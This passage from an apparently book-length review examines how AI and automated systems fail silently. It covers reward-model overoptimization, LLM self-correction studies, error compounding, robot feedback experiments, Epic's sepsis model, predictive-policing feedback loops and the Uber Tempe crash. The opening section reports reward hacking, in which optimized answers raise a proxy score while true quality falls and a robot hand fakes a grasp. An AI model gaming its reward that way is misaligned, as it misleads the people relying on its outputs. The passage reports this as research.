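Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They used its comparisons of 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimized answers for a proxy's score and checked them with the gold model.

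One method, best-of-n, has the AI model write n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As n grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. The gold score followed the formula

gold score = d × (α − βd),

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the AI model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score therefore peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance it is back where it started. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still fitted when they raised n to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, though it moved the AI model much further from its starting point.

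Normally distributed noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score, because with only that noise the score would keep rising. Gao's team think the main cause is that optimization leads to answers unlike any the proxy was trained on, which is an extremal failure in the terms used earlier.

Larger proxies and more comparisons helped. Training one proxy on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training it on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference. A penalty for moving away from the original AI model made training stop earlier but did not improve the gold score at any given distance from that model, though this result may depend on the training settings.

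The team also calculated how much it would help to collect new comparisons during training and retrain the proxy on them. Under their assumptions, which include α and β staying the same in every stage, dividing the training into k stages raises the final gold score by βd × log k. Going from one stage to four therefore helps as much as going from four to sixteen. They didn't test this calculation.

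The gold model's scores are themselves predictions of human preferences. The proxies may share its blind spots, and would then agree with it more than with people. In that case, people's ratings might start to fall sooner than the gold score did. The experiment also leaves out mistakes in the human judgments. The paper mentions one such case, in which a robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't.

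Newer *direct alignment* methods, which train the AI model on human preferences without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that almost the same formula described their results, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Penalizing long answers didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao's team varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect. Developers therefore lack a reliable rule for how far they can safely optimize with the preference data they have.

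A developer who watched only the proxy score would see it keep rising after the answers had started to get worse. Occasional checks by people could reveal when the decline began. The experiments don't show how well such checks would work, because the researchers used the gold score only to measure the damage, not to stop or correct the training.

### Reviewing answers with and without outside help

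Developers can ask a language model to review its own answer before a user sees it. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this with and without outside feedback. The model answered a question, then criticized its answer and answered again, up to twice. In one version, the researchers used the answer key to stop the process once an answer was right. In the other, the model decided whether to keep its answer. The table gives the percentage of right answers on grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA).

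| AI model and test | First answer | After review with answer key | After two reviews alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

The gains with the answer key are weak evidence of the AI models' ability to find their mistakes. The everyday-knowledge questions have five options, so someone who ruled out each wrong answer and guessed again at random would correct half of the mistakes in two attempts. That would raise GPT-3.5's score to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it achieved with the key. GPT-4 corrected only about a fifth of its mistakes. The answer key also prevented the AI models from changing right answers to wrong ones, which they often did when reviewing alone.

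Huang and colleagues found that some earlier successes came from unfair comparisons. A previous study had reported that self-review raised the score on a writing task from 44 to 67, but its review instructions explained the task better than the original ones. When Huang and colleagues explained the task fully at the start, the first answers scored 81.8 and self-review lowered this to 75.1. Having copies of an AI model debate one another did help, but less than the simpler method of taking a majority vote among as many separate responses. In another test on the mathematics problems, a single response was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 83.0% for a debate that used nine responses and 88.2% for a majority vote among nine.

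Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found no reliable evidence that prompting an AI model to criticize itself works on general tasks. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program. It also worked after extensive training for the purpose, and on some tasks that suit it, such as those where the model can check each part of an answer separately.

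Newer results are more mixed. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 openly available AI models revise their answers on three benchmarks with no outside information. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and benchmark, and raised it in many others, sometimes by more than 25 percentage points.

Part of the variation comes from how accurate the AI model was to begin with. If A is its initial accuracy, R the share of wrong answers it corrects and H the share of right answers it spoils, the change in accuracy is

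(1 − A) × R − A × H.

Revision helps only if a model's initial accuracy, A, is below R/(R + H), where R is the share of its wrong answers that it corrects and H is the share of its right answers that it spoils. Llama-3.1-8B on the mathematics problems and Llama-3.1-70B on a reading test both corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The 8B model started at 17.4% accuracy, so it gained 25.5 points even though it spoiled 19.1% of its right answers. The 70B model spoiled only 5.4%, but it lost 1.1 points because it started at 89.3%, above its break-even accuracy of about 87%. The more accurate a model is at the start, the more right answers an unreliable review can spoil and the fewer wrong ones it can correct.

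The smaller AI model's first score is very low for grade-school mathematics, so the gain may partly reflect poor conditions for the first answer, the kind of unfair comparison that Kamoi and colleagues warn about. Zhang also shows that answer formats and limits on reasoning length can change the results. In a comparison of five wordings of the request on the reading test, all five lowered average accuracy, and the more forceful requests to change the answer added more mistakes than corrections.

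AI models trained to reason at length sometimes question a step before anything visibly goes wrong. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) found that 22–35% of these models' self-corrections were of this kind. Many of the doubts were unfounded, but the paper argues that they are still useful because they reveal some hidden errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Li, which found that weaker AI models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones. Li's explanation is that the stronger models' remaining errors are harder to correct.

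An AI model's ability to correct its mistakes may depend mostly on whether it already has what it needs. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that further reasoning can correct a wrong attempt if the AI model could already reach a correct solution from that point. But *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that internal review can't identify information the AI model lacks, and that reviews get worse when the critic has the same blind spots as the author.

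### How early mistakes affect later steps

A longer task gives a system more chances to make a mistake. If each step is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect run falls below half after 69 steps. At 99.9%, that takes 693 steps. This calculation assumes that a mistake doesn't make later mistakes more likely, but Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that it often does.

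In one experiment, AI models received a list of words, each with a number attached. In each turn, the model was given one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The larger models almost always got the first turn right, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of them in the main test, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the AI models' earlier answers with false histories containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an update as right if it added the correct number, even to a wrong total, so an earlier mistake didn't automatically make later updates wrong. When the history contained no errors, AI models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect, so the length of the task alone was not their problem. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history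 rose, probably because language models learn to continue text in the same manner, and a history full of errors makes another error more likely.

Earlier wrong answers still made larger AI models less accurate, but Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode, which reason in writing before they answer, stayed about as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Training for correct results may have made them less likely to continue the pattern of errors, or they may have given less weight to earlier answers. Removing earlier turns from the context also helped the non-thinking models, but asking them to check their work only partly solved the problem.

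Sinha and colleagues' task was artificial, but they found the same effect in tests where agents shop online or search for information. Keeping a written record may help with very simple tasks. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), AI models kept an accurate count when they wrote it down and read it back at every step. They only had to add 1 each time, which is easier than the lookup and addition in Sinha and colleagues' task. Inserting other blocks of text could still disrupt the count. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Laban and colleagues, which found that AI models do not recover after taking a wrong turn in a conversation.

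### Learning from a robot's failures

Observers can often see that a robot has failed but not why. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers nine tasks and about 28,000 simulated runs in which AI models write programs for robots, receive a report on how the programs performed, and revise them.

In one comparison, the AI models wrote programs for five tasks: hanging a wrench, packing syringes, meshing gears, inserting a USB-C plug and routing a cable. They could use expert-written routines and received two rounds of feedback. The table gives their average success rates, in percent, on arrangements of objects they had not practiced on. A program written by people succeeded 82% of the time.

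| AI model | Before feedback | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 41 | 62 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67 | 74 | 77 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44 | 57 | 64 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 33 | 41 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43 | 47 | 48 |
| Kimi K3 | 39 | 43 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45 | 46 | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 38 | 43 | 44 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same on the first attempt, but after the same kind of feedback Opus 5 gained 40 points and GPT-6 Astra gained 5. First-attempt scores were therefore a poor guide to which model would learn from its failures. Most of Opus 5's gains came from two tasks. Its success rate rose from 25% to 97% on hanging the wrench and from 0% to 87% on inserting the plug, but only from 40% to 45% on packing syringes and from 75% to 76% on routing the cable.

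Chen and colleagues then varied the feedback, using Claude Opus 5 and a much weaker starting program. One kind of report described only how each attempt ended. Another gave the result of each robot movement. A third gave the result of each meaningful stage, such as locating the wrench or grasping it. The success rates, in percent, were as follows:

| Feedback | Average | Wrench | Syringes | Gears | Plug | Cable |
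|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting program) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Each attempt | 25 | 7 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 17 |
| Each movement | 36 | 45 | 55 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Each stage | 52 | 90 | 50 | 70 | 20 | 27 |

In the wrench task, the robot missed at the end because it had misjudged the position of the wrench's ring several steps earlier. An agent that saw only the outcome kept changing the final reach. It could sense the failure but not assess it correctly, so it lacked the second of Smith's four requirements for learning from action. Reports on each stage revealed the earlier mistake, but reports on each movement were less useful here because locating an object doesn't involve moving the robot.

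The least detailed report worked best on one task, where a syringe lying across the opening of its container already shows what went wrong. Average success also depended on how the report described the scene. It was 30% when the report gave every object's position in the room's coordinates, 40% when it gave positions relative to the other objects instead, and 52% when it also marked important parts, such as the wrench's ring. The room coordinates were enough to work out the relative positions, but the agent often failed to do so.

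Feedback could also lead an agent to fix a specific failure without improving its model of the situation. The syringes were 150 mm long and the opening was 55 mm wide, yet 17 of the 19 initial programs that agents wrote without the expert routines carried or released the syringe flat over the opening. After feedback, agents often added a fixed height at which to turn the syringe upright. None of them built a general way to check for collisions, although the human programmers had.

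Another experiment gave agents exact information about the scene at first, then made them rely on cameras. This raised average success across seven tasks from 46% to 52%, but the effect varied widely. In a threading task, starting with exact information raised success from 2% to 86%. In a kitchen task, it lowered success from 62% to 33%, because the agent had learned a grasp that needed more precision than the cameras could provide. Programs that agents developed with exact information also usually included fewer checks and fewer ways to recover from mistakes.

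These figures come from simulations with small test sets, so modest differences may be due to chance. The main comparisons also lack a control group that revised its programs without a report, and Zhang's results show that a second attempt alone can make a large difference. The before-and-after figures are therefore weaker evidence that feedback helps. This problem does not affect the comparisons between kinds of report, because every agent in them revised its program.

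### Feedback as a cause

The side-by-side agents provide the strongest evidence that feedback itself matters. They had the same data and learning method, but only one could act on its mistaken estimates and see the results. Other experiments separate the effect of feedback from other causes less clearly. In the self-review tests, the answer key also prevented harmful changes, and the reward-model experiments never used the gold score to correct training.

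The results conflict on whether feedback must come from outside. Thinking mode stopped past errors from causing new ones without any outside signal, while passive agents failed even with millions of recorded steps. The difference may be that the thinking models had access to the whole list of numbers, while the passive agents' records lacked the results of the actions they would have taken. More reasoning can help a system use evidence it already has, but it can't replace a missing observation. The robot experiments suggest that even supplying the observation may not be enough, because an agent can have all the coordinates and still attribute a failure to the wrong step.

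In all these experiments, failure did no serious harm. A simulated robot can drop a syringe thousands of times, and an Atari agent can lose as many games as training requires. Where a single failure does serious harm, developers have to get most of their feedback from old records or from simulations, which have the limits that Smith described.

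## Studies of systems in use

In the experiments described so far, researchers knew the right answers and chose how much to reveal to the system. Staff at hospitals and police departments don't have the right answers and see only a system's output and whatever events people record, so a silent failure stays hidden until someone measures outcomes without relying on the system. Few people have done this, and they did not choose which systems to check at random. Their studies can show how badly a particular system performed, but not how many other systems are failing unnoticed.

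### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. One in three patients who die in a hospital has it. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't be sure whether a patient is developing it. Epic Systems, whose software 56% of American hospitals and health systems use, offers a program that warns doctors about sepsis. Several times an hour, the program uses each patient's electronic record to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert, and Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

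In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked Epic's sepsis prediction program, which hundreds of hospitals had already adopted, against patient records. They studied 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. They identified sepsis mainly from clinical criteria rather than Epic's definition, and found it in 2,552 stays.

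With the threshold at 6, the program raised alerts in 18% of stays (6,971) and missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,709). Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Epic had reported discrimination scores of 0.76 to 0.83 for telling patients with sepsis from those without it, where 0.5 is chance, but Wong and colleagues found a score of 0.63.

The hospital was unlikely to discover this from its daily work. Staff could see that many alerts were false, but a patient whose sepsis the program had missed looked the same on the screen as one without sepsis. Doctors also found and treated most cases without the program's help, so its misses didn't necessarily lead to visible harm. The researchers could count the misses because they had the program's scores, the patients' records, and their own definition of sepsis.

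The definition of sepsis explains much of the disagreement with Epic. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the start of sepsis from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The program had therefore learned to predict the sepsis that doctors recognized, at the time they recognized it. Singh called Epic's definition imprecise and of little clinical use, but he did not call its analysis wrong. This is an example of Smith's "relative consistency", since the program and its specification both left out the cases that doctors miss.

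Epic disputed the findings in a statement that Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic argued that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would produce fewer false alarms. That is true, but a higher threshold would also miss more than 67% of cases, and it wouldn't change the discrimination, which is measured across all thresholds. Epic added that the program would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. These were the patients with sepsis who triggered an alert and had not received antibiotics in time. Finding them could have saved lives, but staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find each one.

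### How doctors' suspicions reach the score

Suppose a doctor notices at 2:00 that a patient is confused and feverish, suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics. At 2:15 the program reads the order from the electronic record. Antibiotics are one of its inputs, so the score rises and triggers an alert. At 3:00 the patient's test results meet the formal criteria for sepsis. A researcher who compares the alert with the criteria will count a correct prediction made 45 minutes early, although the doctor suspected sepsis 15 minutes before the alert.

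Researchers call this *label leakage*, because information about the answer leaks into the data that the program uses to predict it. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured its effect in 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They noted when doctors first ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, all of which can indicate that a doctor suspects sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. They then calculated the program's performance three times, using fewer of its predictions each time:

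| Predictions counted | Discrimination | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout the stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The program appeared accurate when it could use everything in the record, including the treatment. Its scores from before doctors had acted were no better than chance. The figure may be below 0.5 because the method uses the highest score in each stay. When doctors order treatment early, fewer scores are counted, which tends to lower the highest one for patients with sepsis.

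Some of the drop may have come from earlier predictions having less information about the patient, rather than from leakage. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison program that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its discrimination fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's program fell from 0.62 to 0.47. If having less information lowered both equally, it accounts for 0.09 of the 0.15 drop for Epic's program, and the use of doctors' orders accounts for the other 0.06. Whatever the split, Epic's program didn't give doctors a useful warning before they suspected sepsis, which is when they needed one.

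This failure is even harder to notice than missed cases. A hospital that reviewed its alerts would find many for patients who did have sepsis. These alerts would look like successes unless someone compared the time of each one with the time of the doctor's first order.

In reply to this study, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that several organizations had published evidence that the program benefits patients. In one study, by Cull and colleagues, the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after the hospital introduced alerts based on the program. But the study compared patients before and after the change and identified them from billing codes. Alerts may have led staff to record milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if nobody's treatment improved. Suppose a hospital records 100 cases and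 20 patients die. If it starts recording another 50 mild cases and all of them survive, the odds of death fall by 38%, although the same 20 people die. Kamran and colleagues also cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which patients with sepsis did not receive antibiotics any sooner when the hospital used the program.

Performance also varied between hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The program did worse in hospitals that had more patients with sepsis, cancer or several illnesses, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other conditions in very sick people. A hospital with sicker patients would therefore have overestimated how well the program would work if it relied on results from healthier ones.

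### The revised sepsis model

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses a different statistical method and can be trained on a hospital's own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions in 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. The old version's discrimination ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version's from 0.82 to 0.92. When the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors ordered antibiotics, cultures or lactate tests, the new version still scored 0.80 to 0.90. In the cases it caught, its median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first of these orders.

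This is strong evidence that the new version is better, although the outcomes were not fully independent of the program. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If everyone missed a patient's sepsis, the patient would count as not having it, and the lack of an alert would count as correct. Doctors also saw the new version's alerts during the study. If an alert persuaded a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, those orders could help make the alert count as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no significant change in the sepsis rate after the new version was introduced, and all four health systems had already used alerts from the old one. Both facts are reassuring, but the alerts could still have changed which patients doctors treated without changing the total.

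Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the second problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. They ran the new version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the north-eastern United States, before deciding whether to use it. Its discrimination was 0.89 on the definition it was trained on, and 0.85 and 0.94 on two others. Counting only predictions made before the first order for cultures or antibiotics made little or no difference. Counting only those made before the first lactate test lowered discrimination on the training definition from 0.89 to 0.75, although a measure of precision improved.

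The overall figure also depends on which patients a study includes. In this study, 68% of patients went home from the emergency department. Very few of them had sepsis, and they are fairly easy to tell apart from very ill patients. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, discrimination was only 0.75.

Evaluators also choose whether to score a model by patient or by prediction. Most take the highest score from each stay, but staff handle alerts one at a time. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tried both methods on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston, again without showing clinicians the scores. Discrimination was 0.86 by patient but 0.62 by prediction, and false alerts per true alert rose from 6 to 24. Muting further alerts for eight hours after each one, a common way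 to reduce the burden on staff, lowered discrimination to 0.53, and a false alert early in a stay could silence a correct one later.

These hospitals used Epic's general version, without training it on their own patients' data. Dutta and colleagues found a discrimination of 0.84 for individual predictions after local training, so local training may account for some of the difference. The two groups also calculated their figures differently.

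The scores run from 0 to 100, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. In Wong, Currey and colleagues' study, the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and between 29 and 37 at the other three health systems. At those thresholds, a score of 25 would have triggered an alert at Michigan but not at the others. Someone who didn't know this could assume that the same score meant a similar risk at every health system.

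Many health care organizations kept using the old version after better evidence appeared. Epic reported that, as of August 2025, 95 organizations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version, while more than 100 still used the old one. Some of those may have tested it locally and found that it worked, but Wong, Currey and colleagues write that health systems commonly introduce such tools without testing them on their own patients.

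### Predictive policing and the records it creates

A sepsis alert can influence the records that researchers later use to judge it. A predictive policing program can also influence the records it uses for its next predictions, because it suggests where to patrol and officers record the crimes they find there.

PredPol, one of the best-known programs of this kind, borrowed its method from the study of earthquake aftershocks. It assumes that each crime temporarily raises the risk of another nearby. Its predicted crime rate for an area is

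baseline rate + the sum over past recorded crimes of θω × e^(−ωt),

where t is the time since each crime, θ controls how much one crime raises the risk, and ω controls how quickly the effect fades. The formula contains recorded crimes only. If officers find more crimes in an area because they spend more time there, the predicted rate rises even if the true rate stays the same.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated this effect in 2016 using drug-crime records from Oakland, California, and a version of PredPol's algorithm that its makers had published. According to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016), the records already showed far more drug arrests in West Oakland and near International Boulevard than elsewhere. Lum and Isaac compared the algorithm's predictions with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on public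 health surveys. The algorithm would have sent officers disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. When the simulation assumed that officers found additional crime wherever they went, the algorithm sent them to those neighbourhoods even more often.

The Markup (2021) points out that no police force had used the study's predictions. Critics also questioned the estimate of drug crime, since people may buy or use drugs away from home. Lum's organization, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the loop would occur even if the estimate were wrong. That is correct, but it follows from the simulation's assumption that officers find additional crime where the program sends them. The study did not measure how much additional crime real officers find.

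### How strong the loop can be

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the loop mathematically as an urn containing a red ball for area A and a black ball for area B. Each day the police draw a ball, send their only officer to the matching area and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour, which makes them more likely to send the officer there again.

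If an officer is equally likely to find a crime in either area, the police should divide their time equally, but the urn doesn't lead them to do so. If it starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run division is equally likely, so there is a 40% chance that one area ends up with more than 80% of the patrols. Luck in the first few days largely determines the division, and later records appear to confirm it.

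Now suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share of the patrols eventually approaches 100%. But when the rates are this close, the approach is so slow that, over any realistic period, early luck matters more than the difference in crime. If the model starts with one ball of each colour, A typically still gets about a fifth of the patrols after a million recorded crimes.

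The mistake is to count crimes without accounting for how often the police visited each area. After 100 visits to A and 900 to B, the police would have recorded about 10 crimes in A and 99 in B, making crime seem about ten times as common in B. Dividing by the number of visits gives the correct rates of 10% and 11%. Ensign and colleagues show that changing the program's inputs can prevent the runaway loop without changing the program.

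Reports from the public also weaken the loop, because people can report a crime whether or not an officer is there. For the same two areas, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives these long-run results, assuming that public reports reflect the true crime rates:

| Weight given to crimes that patrols find | Weight given to public reports | Area A's share of patrols |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 47.6% (the correct share) |
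| 50% | 50% | 46.4% |
| 90% | 10% | 37.6% |
| 99% | 1% | 9.0% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

An equal mixture of patrol records and public reports almost removes the distortion, but some remains as long as patrol records have any weight. The danger therefore depends heavily on the type of crime, because victims often report burglaries, while most drug possession is recorded only when an officer finds it. Even a program that uses only public reports will be wrong about any areas where people distrust the police and report fewer crimes, though its own patrols will not have caused the error.

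### What happened in field trials

A randomized trial in Los Angeles provides evidence that predictive policing doesn't always make arrests more biased. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed arrests in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map with 20 small target areas. An algorithm selected the areas on randomly chosen days, and a human analyst selected them on the others. The officers didn't know which method had been used. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, rather than drug arrests.

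The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between days when officers used the algorithm's map and days when they did not. On days when they used it, total arrests were about the same in two divisions and slightly lower in the third. Arrests inside the target areas roughly doubled, but the algorithm had also picked areas with more crime. Arrests per recorded crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third, at 8.5% compared with 14.9%.

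The trial is good evidence that using the algorithm instead of the analysts' maps did not change who was arrested. It can't show whether arrests were already biased, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge, because algorithm days and analyst days could share the same bias. It is also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop that builds up over time. The two kinds of day alternated at random within the same divisions, so any distortion in the crime records could have affected predictions on both. And if patrols caused some crimes to be recorded, dividing arrests by recorded crimes would hide part of the patrols' effect.

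Brantingham and colleagues say there may be reason for pessimism if a program uses arrests or crimes that officers have discretion to pursue. This fits Ensign and colleagues' result and reconciles the trial with the Oakland simulation. The feedback loop should be strong for drug crimes, which the simulation used, and weak for crimes that victims usually report, which the trial used.

Evidence that these programs reduce crime is mixed. A 2015 study in Los Angeles found that crime fell by an average of 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts', but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* notes that several of the study's authors had a financial stake in PredPol. It also describes a randomized trial by the research organization RAND in Shreveport, Louisiana, that found no meaningful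 drop in property crime. Jabri's *Algorithmic Policing* (2023) used the locations of a deployed program's target areas in a large urban jurisdiction and found that the resulting police presence reduced serious property crime.

These results do not show whether a runaway loop has developed in a police department that used such a program for years. To find out, a researcher would need the program's past predictions, records of where officers went, and a measure of crime that does not depend on police presence, such as a survey of victims. The Markup reported that independent reviews have been rare because the companies have not released their raw data. A department's crime records alone would show officers finding crime where the program had sent them, whether the predictions were accurate or the patrols had produced the pattern.

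## Investigations of single failures

Investigators of a single failure can sometimes answer questions that routine records leave open, because they can recover logs, interview witnesses and demand documents. This section covers four cases: a test car, a welfare rule, AI models in a security exercise and a coding agent. The questions for each are what the system assumed, how firmly it acted on that assumption, what evidence there was against the assumption, why the evidence changed nothing, and what the investigators blamed.

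### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test an automated driving system hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The woman, whose surname Fortune (2019) gives as Herzberg, was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

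The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead and the car was travelling at 44 mph. The car could have stopped in 2.1 seconds at full braking, so it had enough time to stop before hitting her.

To predict where an object would go, the software first classified it as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. It then combined the usual goal of that class with the object's past positions. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane usually continues along the lane. The software assigned no goal to an unknown object, so it treated the object as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its past positions.

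The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Its log shows how the changes of class affected its predictions:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the left lane and stationary |
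| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, which showed that she was walking across the road. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to compare positions, it predicted that she would move along the lane, because vehicles and bicycles usually do.

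The discarded positions would have been enough to predict the collision. Herzberg was about 10 feet from the median when the radar detected her and about 20 feet from it 1.7 seconds later. At that pace, she would be a little over 40 feet from the median when the car arrived, which put her in the car's lane, about 33 to 47 feet from the median. This rough calculation from the NTSB's measurements needs only two positions and a straight line. It doesn't require knowing what the object is.

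Even if the software had classified her correctly, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road. It assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing only by tracking someone as a pedestrian without interruption. Yet Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and their training included scenarios with motorized dummies to prepare them for this.

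The system drove as if its classification of the object were reliable. It held a speed of about 44 mph while the classification kept changing, although the changes were a sign that it had not reliably identified the object. A more cautious design would have slowed the car until the classification settled.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency, which Uber had defined as a situation that required braking harder than 0.71 g or a very abrupt change in braking. The software then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the danger and gave the operator a chance to take over, but it didn't alert the operator when that second began. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. After the delay, the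 software would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

The car had lost most of the useful time before the suppressed braking that the NTSB describes. By a rough calculation from the logged speeds, braking at the software's limit of 0.71 g from the moment it recognized the emergency would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. A correct prediction two seconds earlier would have let the car stop within both limits.

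Volvo's own emergency braking could also have helped, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. This was because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

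The second was the operator in the driver's seat. A camera showed that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down at the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start to react in time.

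The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with *automation complacency*, the tendency of people to monitor a machine less carefully when it rarely fails. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgment, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. By law the NTSB does not assign blame, so "probable cause" isn't a finding of legal fault.

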